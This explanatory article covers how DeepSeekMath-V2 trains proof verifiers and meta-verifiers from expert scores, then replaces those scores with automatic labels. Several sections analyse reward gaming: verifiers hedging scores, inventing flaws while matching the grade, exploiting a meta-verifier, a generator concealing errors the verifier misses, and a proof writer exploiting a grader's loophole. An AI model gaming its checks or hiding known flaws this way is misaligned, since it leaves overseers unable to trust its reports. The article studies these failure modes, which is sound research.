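# Training verifiers to find flaws in proofs without reference solutions, and what human experts contribute

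## DeepSeekMath-V2: teaching a verifier from expert scores

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and also checks them. Researchers usually train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, criticize this method because a model can reach the correct answer through a mistake, and because many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check.

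What the team wanted was a verifier: a model that reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of the flaws and gives a score, without a reference solution (a known correct solution to compare the proof with). Mathematicians do this whenever they referee work on an open problem. The first half of the method tries to teach it from mathematicians' scores. (Automatic labels took over in the last two rounds of training, but they came from models that had learned from those scores.)

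### Problems, proofs and grading rules

The team crawled 17,503 problems from the contest collections of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They favoured olympiads, the tests that select olympiad teams, and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. The figure is the number of problems, not the number of graded proofs.

To produce proofs for grading, they used a variant of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, an in-house reasoning model without special training in theorem proving. Its proofs tended to be short and full of errors, so they prompted it to revise its work over several rounds, with the stated aim of making the proofs fuller and more rigorous. The revision probably also helped the verifier, because mistakes are harder to spot in a revised proof, and a verifier trained only on sloppy proofs can do well just by detecting sloppiness.

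From these the team drew a random sample across different types of problem, and mathematical experts scored each proof under a short set of rules:

- A proof scores 1 if it is completely correct and shows every step clearly.
- It scores 0.5 if it is generally correct but leaves out some details or makes minor errors.
- It scores 0 if it does not address the problem, contains a fatal error or has severe omissions.
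- Citing a paper does not remove the need to prove the cited result. A proof that relies on such a result without a complete and correct proof of it cannot score 1.

These rules are the same for every problem, unlike an olympiad marking scheme. A marking scheme might give two points for a particular lemma, so nobody can write it until someone has solved the problem. General rules can be written without a solution, but the score then depends mostly on whether flaws are "minor", "severe" or "fatal", and the rules don't define these words. For example, if a proof by induction skips its first case, whether that is a missing detail or a severe omission depends on how hard the case is. An expert decides, and the verifier has to learn from many such decisions how to tell the two apart.

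The rule about citations makes sense for contests, where a writer could otherwise answer a problem by citing a paper that already solves it. It wouldn't work for research papers, because they rely so heavily on cited theorems that a grader who applied the rule strictly would deny almost all of them a score of 1.

### What the reward pays

DeepSeek trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many responses, a formula gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. Training started from a version of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp already fine-tuned on mathematical and coding problems. For each proof, the model had to write an analysis explaining why the key or doubtful steps were right or wrong, and then give a score.

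The reward has two factors. The format reward is 1 if the response contains a fixed opening phrase and a score in the required place, and 0 otherwise. It only checks that an analysis is there. The score reward measures how close the verifier came to the expert. If $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's, then

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

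With three possible scores on each side, the whole payment schedule fits in a small table (assuming the format is right).

| Expert's score | Verifier answers 0 | Verifier answers 0.5 | Verifier answers 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

As the middle column shows, a verifier that ignores the proof and always answers 0.5 earns at least half the maximum. If the experts' scores split evenly between the three levels, it averages 2/3, while always answering 0 or always answering 1 averages 1/2, and picking at random averages 5/9. More generally, if a share $q$ of the proofs has an expert score of 0.5, always answering 0.5 averages $(1+q)/2$. Always answering 0 does better only when experts gave more than half of all proofs a 0, which is plausible with a generator this prone to error.

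The same thing happens on a single proof when the verifier is uncertain. Suppose it assigns a 45% probability to a fatal error (score 0), 45% to a clean proof (score 1) and 10% to a minor error (score 0.5). Answering 0 or 1 has an expected reward of 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, while answering 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. The formula therefore gives the highest expected reward to the least likely score, because the median minimises expected absolute error. Rewarding only exact matches would avoid this, but it would penalise a near miss as much as confusing a perfect proof with a worthless one.

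This hedging probably matters little in practice. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that earn more reward than the group's average. If every response gives a score of 0.5, all earn the same reward and none is reinforced. Once some responses give scores that reflect the proof's actual quality, they consistently earn more than the constant answer. Hedging should survive mainly on proofs whose quality the verifier cannot judge.

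### The right score with an invented flaw

There is a worse problem that better scoring does not fix. Take this proof that √2 + √3 is irrational: "√2 and √3 are both irrational. The sum of two irrational numbers is irrational. Therefore √2 + √3 is irrational."

The conclusion is true, but the middle sentence is false, since √2 and −√2 are both irrational and their sum is 0. Everything hangs on that sentence, so an expert would give the proof a 0. (A correct proof squares the sum. If $r = \sqrt2 + \sqrt3$ were rational, then $r^2 = 5 + 2\sqrt6$, so $\sqrt6 = (r^2-5)/2$ would be rational as well, and it isn't.)

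Now suppose the verifier writes two different analyses of this proof. One points to the middle sentence, gives the counterexample and scores the proof 0. The other objects to the first sentence: √3 solves the equation $x^2 - 3 = 0$, which has whole-number coefficients, so √3 must be rational, and the score is 0. That objection is nonsense. It is an invented flaw, one that the verifier reports but the proof does not contain. Yet the reward for both analyses is

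$$1 \times (1 - |0 - 0|) = 1.$$

Training therefore reinforces them equally. A verifier could learn that long proofs of a certain kind usually fail, give them a 0 for that reason, and attach plausible-sounding criticism. Its scores would look excellent, but anyone who used its analysis to repair the √2 + √3 proof would rewrite the one correct sentence.

Shao and colleagues saw this as a critical weakness, and later measurements suggest they were right. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eleven model configurations judge university-level proofs and compared the models' reasons with experts' notes. On average, the models rejected about 57% of the invalid proofs, or about 45% counting only rejections whose reasons held up against the notes. So roughly one in five correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, it was one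 in four.

Those were general-purpose models, so the figures show that the habit is common but not whether a reward for scores makes it worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) has some evidence that it does. In its experiments on models that pick the better of two responses, training on verdicts alone reduced the agreement between the models' reasons and those of human judges.

### Grading the analyses

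To address this, DeepSeek went back to mathematical experts and asked them to score the first verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. The team used these scores to train a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the analysis and judges whether the analysis is reasonable.

The meta-verifier checks that the proof contains what the analysis attributes to it, that each reported flaw exists, and that the analysis explains the flaw accurately. It does not have to solve the problem or decide whether the proof is correct, and it ignores praise for the proof, even when the praise is wrong. An analysis gets 0 if every flaw it reports is false, and 0.5 if some are real and some are false. If all of them are real, or if the analysis reports none, the meta-verifier also checks the wording and whether the score fits the flaws reported. The analysis gets 0.5 if there is a problem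 with either, and 1 otherwise.

The team then multiplied this rating into the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The table below shows how the rewards change for the √2 + √3 proof, which has an expert score of 0. The last column assumes that the meta-verifier applies its rules correctly.

| What the analysis reports | Score given | Reward before | Meta-verifier's rating | Reward after |
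|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false middle sentence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "√3 is rational" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No flaw at all | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No flaw at all | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The invented flaw now gets no reward, as intended. In the last row, the analysis that passes the worthless proof gets the top rating from the meta-verifier because it made no criticisms, and so no false ones. The rules explicitly require this even if the proof has obvious errors. The analysis still gets no reward overall, but only because its score reward is zero and the team multiplied the score reward by the rating. If they had averaged the two, it would have received 0.5.

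The new reward pushes an uncertain verifier toward accepting proofs, a side effect that Shao and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the verifier assigns 60% probability to a fatal error and 40% to a clean proof, but cannot find the error. Under the old reward, its best answer was 0, with an expected reward of 0.6 whatever criticism it invented. Under the new one, passing the proof earns 0.4, while a 0 with no stated flaw earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A 0 with a guessed flaw earns more than 0.4 only if the guess is right over two thirds of the time when an error exists. This bias may be acceptable in exchange for honest criticism, but it is awkward when the verifier's score later serves as a reward for writing proofs, because every false acceptance (a flawed proof that the verifier passes) then rewards the proof generator, the model that writes the proofs, for bad work.

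No one checks the meta-verifier's reasons. Its training reward has the same two factors as the first verifier's, so it too can earn full marks for the right rating with a bad explanation. The argument for not adding another checker is that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues add that models need fewer examples to learn to check. In the running example, rejecting the second analysis is easier because it only requires knowing that √3 is irrational, whereas finding the real error requires doubting a sentence that sounds like a textbook theorem.

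In the end the team trained one model on both sets of expert grades, so the finished verifier can also do the meta-verifier's job.

### From 0.85 to 0.96

On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

Each rating is 0, 0.5 or 1, so an average of 0.85 means that between 15% and 30% of the analyses got less than 1. The share is 15% if all of those got 0, and 30% if they all got 0.5. At an average of 0.96, the share is 4% to 8%. The improvement was probably larger among analyses that criticise something, because an analysis that reports no flaws gets a 1 almost automatically. If half of the analyses reported no flaws both times and all of these got a 1, the average for the other half rose from 0.70 to 0.92.

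Some of this apparently big improvement is surely real, but the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Higher ratings were therefore to be expected whether its criticisms became more accurate or only more convincing to the meta-verifier. Holding out proofs guards against memorisation, but not against a verifier that has learned to exploit the meta-verifier's weaknesses. Experts could test for this by grading a shuffled mix of old and new analyses without knowing which was which, but Shao and colleagues report no such comparison for this result.

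The rating also doesn't always penalize missed flaws. If a proof has two fatal errors and the analysis reports only one, the analysis still gets a rating of 1, because the reported error is real and justifies scoring the proof 0. A verifier could therefore raise its average rating without finding more errors, by dropping the criticisms least likely to be correct.

The unchanged accuracy limits how far this can have gone, because a verifier that simply stopped reporting flaws would pass flawed proofs and score less accurately. The limit is loose, though, because overall accuracy can stay level while wrong rejections turn into wrong acceptances, and the new reward pushes in that direction. Separate accuracy rates for valid and invalid proofs would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only that accuracy held.

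*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) measures verification more fully. It uses a benchmark with a label on every step and reports the number of false errors per proof separately from the share of true errors found. DeepSeekMath-V2's rise to 0.96 mostly reflects a change in false errors. The verifier probably invented flaws much less often, given that the judge had learned from expert grades and had a fairly easy task. The score doesn't show whether the verifier also became better at finding flaws.

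### What the experts supplied

The experts' role was limited to three contributions. First, they provided the working standard for grading. DeepSeek's team wrote the rules to mirror how experts assess proofs, and the experts' decisions established what "minor" and "fatal" meant in practice. Second, they scored each sampled proof. Third, they judged whether the criticisms in the verifier's analyses were true and whether those criticisms justified its score.

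The experts did not have to provide reference solutions, marking schemes for individual problems, step-level labels or corrected proofs. An expert who gave the √2 + √3 proof a 0 did not have to record which sentence was false. This reduces the work needed for each label, but it also caused the invented-flaw problem, because the training data contained the experts' scores without their reasons.

Shao and colleagues do not report in the main text how many proofs or analyses the experts scored. This makes the method harder to copy, because collecting fifty thousand grades is a much larger project than collecting a few hundred. For comparison, Kong and colleagues trained their verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations, each much more detailed than a single score.

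### Tests and criticisms in 2026

Kong and colleagues also ran a useful ablation that DeepSeek did not report. They trained two verifiers from the same 35-billion-parameter model, rewarding one for its verdicts alone and the other for its reasons as well, then compared their verdicts on 94 held-out proofs. The verifier rewarded only for verdicts rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs (its true negative rate), while the one also rewarded for reasons rejected 72.1%. The share of valid proofs accepted was nearly the same, at 65.5% and 66.1% respectively.

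This result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Even if all 94 proofs had been invalid, a difference of 4.8 points would come to fewer than five proofs. A difference in design also limits how far the result applies to DeepSeek. The meta-verifier in this experiment can penalise a missed flaw because it compares each analysis with an expert's notes on the same proof, whereas DeepSeek's has no such notes. That might be why rewarding reasons improved the verdicts here but did not change the accuracy of DeepSeek's scores, though the models and the proofs differ too.

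Other groups have applied the idea to general-purpose judges, the models that decide which of two responses is better. In *R-Align* (2026), the judge earns 1 if its verdict is right and a second model accepts its reasons, and 0 otherwise. This is DeepSeek's product without the half marks. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* used the same all-or-nothing principle, which raised the measured agreement with human reasons from 25% to 37%. For *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a general language model, the developers cut the reward when a judge reached the right preference through flawed logic. Over 200 training steps, this improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark they used. None of these experiments involved proofs, but they make it less likely that the benefit is specific to DeepSeek's set-up, and they suggest that it is modest.

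The most direct criticism of the multiplication comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who trained models in *OmniVerifier-M1* to judge whether a picture matches its description. If the verdict is wrong, the product is zero however good the reasons are, so a verifier that starts out with poor verdicts gets almost no training signal about its reasons. They proved that the signal shrinks in proportion to the accuracy of the verdicts and becomes noisier. When they split verdicts and reasons into tasks with separate rewards, one model's benchmark score rose from 0.654 before training to 0.680, compared with 0.671 using the product. The gap between the two methods was similarly small for a second model.

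The objection is weaker for DeepSeek. A score that is off by one level still earns half the score reward, so good reasons still earn some credit. The product is zero only when the verifier confuses a 0 with a 1. Splitting the rewards would also need care under DeepSeek's rules, because a separate reward for analyses would give full marks for reporting no flaws. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by rewarding reasons only on pictures with a known fault, where the verifier has to mark the faulty region.

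They also object that when a model does the meta-verifying, the verifier may learn to exploit that model's weaknesses. This objection is harder to dismiss. They instead use a simple formula that measures how well the marked region overlaps with the correct one. A proof has no such region. The nearest equivalent would be the location of each error, which DeepSeek's experts did not have to record.

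The closest thing to a replication is NVIDIA's system for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) kept DeepSeek's scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. They trained on 236,360 examples of models verifying proofs and 52,016 examples of models checking analyses, so models did the work that DeepSeek had given to experts. The filters on these examples mostly checked form, such as whether a verification ended in a readable score.

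However, the replication is only partial. NVIDIA's model learned meta-verification by imitating those examples. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the model to write proofs. They largely used DeepSeek's reward function but dropped the part that rewards a proof generator for assessing its own work, which is where the meta-verifier's rating was used. They also did not compare training with and without the 52,016 examples. Still, the model trained on this mixture was a far stricter verifier than the one they started from. When a proof had to pass all eight verification runs, the share of incorrect proofs accepted fell from 31.6% to 4.5%, and the share of correct proofs rejected rose from 22.8% to 69.1%. The correctness labels came from a jury of three other models.

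The olympiad's official grades then provided a small test of how well models can check one another's grading. Official graders gave one point out of seven to each of two submitted proofs that NVIDIA's verifier had scored higher. The jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 had also scored them too high, so it did not catch the error. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share. The total error was small, about two points out of 42.

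## DeepSeekMath-V2: replacing expert labels with automatic ones

DeepSeek built the verifier to train a better proof generator. A better generator makes different mistakes from those in the proofs the experts first scored, so the team needed labels for new and harder proofs throughout the project. By the end, the team got those labels by running the verifier many times on each proof.

### Why the first labels were not enough

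Shao and colleagues trained the system in rounds. In each round they first improved the verifier, then trained a copy of it to generate proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined the proof-writing and proof-checking skills of the previous round.

A generator trained this way gets better at writing proofs, but also at writing flawed proofs that the verifier accepts. If the verifier misses a certain kind of gap four times out of five, a proof with that gap earns the full reward four times out of five, and training makes such proofs more common. Meanwhile, the verifier has learned from the cruder errors of an older model. It most needs to train on proofs whose flaws it may miss in a single attempt, but those proofs need labels first.

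Experts could supply the labels, but more and more slowly as the problems got harder and the errors subtler. As an intermediate step, the team ran the verifier several times on each proof and gave the analyses to the experts, who decided which of the suspected flaws were real. This is quicker than checking a proof from scratch, but an expert who works from a list may overlook a flaw that isn't on it. Unfortunately, Shao and colleagues do not report how often the experts found flaws that the verifier had missed. An automatic version of this stage would lose those flaws.

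The team drew two conclusions from the halfway stage. The first was that more passes make it more likely that at least one catches a real flaw. The second was that reviewing a reported flaw, which they considered easier than finding one from scratch, is the meta-verifier's job. If both are true, a model can take over the experts' part.

### Is confirming a flaw easier than finding one?

This assumption is older than proof verifiers. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries of short texts, and gave the example that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding it. People looking for flaws in the summaries found about 50% more of them when they could see the model's critiques, mostly by adopting those critiques. So they could recognise flaws that they had not found themselves, at least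 with the original passage in front of them. The experiments also suggested that models may have information about flaws that they do not state, which a labelling method that counts only stated flaws cannot use.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of programs, and paid contractors to plant subtle bugs for it to find. It caught substantially more of them than other contractors did, even though those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each review. It also reported more nonexistent bugs than people do. When contractors edited its critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted the model's comments and more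 rarely added their own. If DeepSeek's experts behaved similarly, they mainly removed false reports of flaws, which is easier to automate than reading a proof to find flaws.

In a further test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported one, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The comparison makes CriticGPT look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

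But this work also gives reason for doubt. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because contractors may struggle to judge a critique that makes an obscure claim. Contractors agreed with one another more often about which critiques were good when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained without planted bugs did worse. Confirming a critique was easier for people who already knew part of the answer, but DeepSeek's meta-verifier has no description of a known flaw.

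Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the assumption directly with 32 university graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese school mathematics tests. People who answered from scratch were right 66% of the time. Those who first criticised two earlier answers were right 82.5% of the time, and those who judged two such critiques were right 90.6% of the time. Each stage took about 15 minutes per question. Some of this gain comes from pooling other people's work, but a majority vote among five people answering from scratch, at about the same total effort, reached only 82%.

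Language models gained much less from the same procedure. When both critiques were wrong, the two models the team examined most closely found the right answer less than 5% of the time. Both models are small and now old, and multiple-choice questions are a poor stand-in for proofs, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the approach.

Audits of stronger models are more encouraging. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective mistakes, and a second call to GPT-5 to check each report and remove false ones. The researchers examined 316 of the remaining reports and confirmed 263 of them (83%). When they planted 90 mistakes in their own papers, the system found only 60%, and a second check cannot recover mistakes that were never reported.

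*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) includes a smaller audit of proofs. Two experts reviewed 29 errors flagged by a model and confirmed 26. The model flagged the other three because it had compared the proofs with a longer human proof that also covered the case of a cube. It treated the missing case as an error, although the statement to be proved did not require it.

So the assumption looks reasonable for people and for strong models. It only concerns flaws that some pass has already reported, however.

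### The labelling rule

DeepSeek's procedure for labelling a proof has three steps:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw (a score of 0 or 0.5), a model writes $m$ meta-checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. The procedure then takes the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least $k$ of them are valid, the proof gets that score. If no pass produced a valid report of a flaw, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases the team discards the proof or sends it to experts.

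The bad proof from the previous section claims that the sum of two irrational numbers is always irrational. Suppose three of sixteen analyses give it a 0 for that false claim, one gives it a 0 for the mistaken reason that √3 is rational, and twelve pass it. The meta-checks should confirm the first three and reject the fourth. With $k = 2$, the proof then gets a 0, even though three quarters of the analyses passed it.

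That is why the procedure takes a majority vote among meta-checks but not among verification passes. If each pass has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, a majority of sixteen passes will report it less than 1% of the time. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that on olympiad proofs, adding passes under a majority vote changed almost nothing, while rejecting a proof if any pass reported a flaw gave steady gains.

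Rejecting a proof when any single report finds a flaw only works with a good model, though. Huang and colleagues examined proofs that their verifiers had rejected but human graders had marked correct. Of 20 objections from GPT-5, 18 identified real problems, half of them minor, while 18 of 20 from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, were nonsense. DeepSeek's meta-checks and the threshold $k$ guard against such nonsensical objections.

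A model can learn from labels it made itself because producing each label takes far more computation than a single pass. Training then rewards a single pass for matching the label, so the verifier learns to find in one pass the flaws that previously took sixteen.

Because the rule as written focuses on the lowest score, one mistaken analysis can leave a proof without a label. Suppose ten analyses give a proof 0.5 for the same real gap, and one gives it 0 for an invented fatal error. The 0 is the lowest score, and the meta-checks reject it, so the proof gets no label even though ten analyses agreed on the correct score.

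### A calculation with sixteen passes

Shao and colleagues do not give values for $n$, $m$ and $k$ in the main text, so the numbers here are illustrative. Let $n = 16$ and $k = 2$. Suppose a pass finds a real flaw in a flawed proof 20% of the time and reports an invented flaw in a valid proof 5% of the time. Suppose also that a majority of the meta-checks confirms 90% of real flaws and 10% of invented ones.

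The calculation assumes that passes are independent, so whether one pass finds the flaw, and whether the meta-checks confirm it, does not affect the next pass. For simplicity, it also assumes that all analyses reporting a flaw give the same score, and it ignores invented flaws in proofs that have real ones.

For a flawed proof, each pass produces a confirmed flaw with probability $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. The chance that none of the sixteen does is

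$$0.82^{16} \approx 0.04,$$

and the chance that exactly one does is

$$16 \times 0.18 \times 0.82^{15} \approx 0.15.$$

In the remaining 81% of cases, at least two passes produce a confirmed flaw, and the proof gets the right label. For a valid proof, each pass has a $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$ chance of inventing a flaw that is then confirmed, and the same formulas give the second row of the table.

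| | Labelled flawed | Set aside | Labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proof | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Valid proof | 0.3% | 7% | 92% |

This is an impressive result for a verifier that misses four out of five flaws on a single reading. The 4% of flawed proofs that still get a 1 include about 2.8% of flawed proofs in which no pass finds the flaw. In the other 1.4%, at least one pass finds it, but the meta-checks wrongly reject every correct report, so no confirmed flaw remains.

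The threshold mostly protects valid proofs. With $k = 1$, a single invented flaw that was confirmed would fail a proof, and nearly 8% of valid proofs would get the wrong label. With $k = 2$, the procedure sets almost all of these aside instead. However, it also sets aside the 15% of flawed proofs whose flaw only one pass could find and confirm, and these are probably some of the most instructive examples for the verifier.

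### Flaws that no pass can see

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the sixteen passes are independent. They all come from the same model with the same instructions, so if one overlooks a flaw, the others are more likely to overlook it too.

Suppose that in 10% of flawed proofs no pass can ever see the flaw, while the rest behave as before. The share of flawed proofs that get a 1 rises from 4% to

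$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.04 \approx 0.14.$$

The next table shows what more passes would do, keeping $k = 2$.

| Passes | Flawed proofs wrongly passed, no blind spot | Flawed proofs wrongly passed, 10% blind spot | Valid proofs wrongly failed | Valid proofs set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.2% | 13.8% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 32 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 1.1% | 14% |
| 64 | under 0.01% | 10.0% | 4.1% | 23% |

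More passes remove random errors but leave the 10% unchanged. They give the verifier more chances to report flaws that don't exist, so more valid proofs are wrongly marked down unless the team also raises $k$.

Even partial blind spots cause trouble. Suppose half of all flaws each have a 35% chance of being found in a given pass, and the other half have a 5% chance. The average is still 20%, but after sixteen passes about 24% of flawed proofs get a 1, compared with 4% when every flaw has a 20% chance. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) works out the general theory. The flaws that survive the first checks tend to be the ones the checker is bad at finding, so each further check is less likely to catch those that remain. If the checker can't detect some flaws at all, more checks can't raise reliability beyond a certain limit.

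*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* has the best measurements of the invisible share of errors in practice, and they depend heavily on the kind of mathematics. On competition proofs, eight passes of GPT-5.4 mini together found around 90% of the wrong steps. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected errors, eight passes still missed roughly 40% of the known errors. A few more passes might have found some of the missed errors in either set, so not necessarily all of them are invisible to the model.

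The clearest case comes from 16 AI-written solutions to research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. A single pass of GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and adding passes hardly changed this. The set is tiny, but this pattern is what a blind spot would produce, because the model found about half of the errors on the first pass and kept missing the others. When the model split each proof into small self-contained pieces and checked each one separately, a single pass found 66% of the errors, and more passes raised this to 71%. So the model could find some of the errors that it missed when it read the whole proof at once.

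Asking the verifier different questions also helps. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found two common reasons why verifiers accept bad olympiad proofs. Sometimes the verifier repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it. At other times it fills a gap with its own argument, then accepts the proof as if it contained that argument. Both errors can easily recur on every pass. The team used an AI coding agent to search for instructions that would prevent them, including one that tells the verifier to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial.

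Twelve sets of instructions together caught 137 of 140 flaws, while the best single set caught 108. This comparison overstates the benefit, because the search for instructions continued until they covered these same proofs. With another model, Qwen3.5-35B, the same twelve caught only 90. They also produced more false alarms, rejecting up to 37% of correct proofs. DeepSeek's procedure would probably produce better labels with sixteen varied passes than with sixteen identical ones, provided the meta-checks can handle the extra false alarms.

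A verifier's blind spot does more harm in training than in a single evaluation. A flawed proof that every pass accepts gets the label 1, and the next round of training rewards the verifier for accepting it. The generator then gets full reward for writing more proofs like it. Both models were also trained from the same earlier model, so the generator is likely to make the kinds of error that the verifier misses. Using models from different companies reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, since the three-model jury still overrated two of NVIDIA's olympiad proofs.

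### How good were the labels?

In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced expert labelling entirely. Proofs that it could not label were presumably discarded, since experts were no longer labelling any. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks showed the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they give no figure for the agreement. They also do not say how many proofs the experts checked or how those proofs were chosen.

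A single figure for agreement would not have settled much anyway. Suppose the problems are so hard that 90% of the generator's proofs are flawed, and keep the earlier assumptions, including the 10% blind spot. Experts would then agree with about 86% of the automatic labels, but mostly on proofs labelled flawed. Of the proofs labelled correct, 57% would actually be flawed, because valid proofs are so rare that the overlooked flawed ones outnumber them. If half of the generator's proofs were valid, that share would be 13%. Judging the labels therefore requires knowing how often experts agree with each kind of label and how hard the problems were.

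An expert who reviews only the flaws that the passes reported will catch invented flaws but not missed ones. To find those, experts have to read from scratch a sample of the proofs labelled correct. A later system, ProofVerifier, relies on human audits of samples.

Expert labels also contain mistakes. In the review by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5 found nine critical errors in supposedly correct proofs and Gemini 3 Pro found eight, all of which the original human graders had missed. When automatic labels and experts disagree, the automatic label would therefore sometimes be right. This is a good reason to examine individual disagreements, and it makes an undisclosed agreement rate even harder to interpret.

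### Paying the generator to admit flaws

The labels were for the verifier, but DeepSeek also wanted the generator to check its own work. Asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found errors. So the team changed the reward. The generator had to follow each proof with an analysis in the verifier's format, including a score for itself, and its reward became

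$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z).$$

Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is the reward for the generator's self-assessment, calculated by multiplying the closeness of its score to the verifier's by the meta-verification rating of its analysis. The table shows typical cases, assuming the format is right and the meta-verification follows its rules.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's assessment of its own proof | Reward |
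|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, no flaws | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, names the real gap | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1, no flaws | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, names the fatal error | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1, no flaws | 0 |

For any given proof, an honest assessment earns a higher reward than a false claim. The generator does best by finding and repairing flaws before it answers, and by admitting any it can't repair. The weights give an honestly assessed success 0.76 more reward than an honestly assessed failure. If this gap were small, the generator would have less incentive to attempt full proofs of hard problems.

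However, the reward measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, even when the verifier is wrong. Suppose the generator writes a proof with a fatal error that it detects but the verifier misses. If it doesn't report the error and gives itself a 1, its reward is 1.00. If it reports the error and gives itself a 0, its score and the verifier's disagree completely, $R_Z$ is zero, and its reward is only 0.76. The formula therefore rewards reporting a flaw only when the verifier also finds it.

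### Surviving sixty-four passes

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used a single model to write and check proofs in a long search. The model first writes 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. Every round selects the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report flaws. The model then writes a revised proof for each pair. The search ends after sixteen rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 of its checks.

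Ordinary errors are unlikely to survive this test. If each pass has a 20% chance of detecting a flaw, the flaw has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 64 independent passes. That chance rises to about 4% if the detection rate is 5%, and to more than 50% if the rate is 1%, while a flaw that the passes cannot detect always survives.

Valid proofs would also struggle to pass this test. With the 5% rate of invented flaws from the earlier calculation, only about 4% of them would pass. Proofs of all the problems that the system fully solved did pass, so by then the model must have invented flaws in polished proofs much less than 5% of the time, unless the search tried enough versions for one to pass by chance.

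Revision creates a further problem, because each round removes only the flaws that the checker reports. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a loop can settle on a wrong proof that both the writer and the checker consider basically correct. For 28 of 30 hard olympiad problems, an earlier system produced a solution that its internal grader gave full marks in five separate calls, but a grader with reference solutions judged most of these completely wrong. Repeated approval can therefore be weak evidence that a proof is correct. This case is not purely a blind spot, however, because Dang and colleagues traced it to a loophole in the grader's instructions that the writer had learned to exploit.

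Their remedy is to extract the doubtful claims from a proof and have fresh copies of the model try to prove each claim and its opposite. These copies never see the surrounding argument, so it can't mislead them. They suspect that DeepSeek needed 64 checks per proof because the argument can mislead a checker in this way. They estimate that DeepSeek's search costs about $3,000 per problem, allowing for up to 64,000 model calls. The true maximum may be higher, because each round produces 512 revised proofs, and analyzing each one 64 times would take almost 33,000 calls per round.

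### Results from experts and from the verifier

Mathematical experts graded the search's best proof for each contest problem. The results were among the strongest of any system in late 2025:

| Contest | Result | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on a fifth | 73.8% |
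| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the last | 98.3% (118 of 120 points) |

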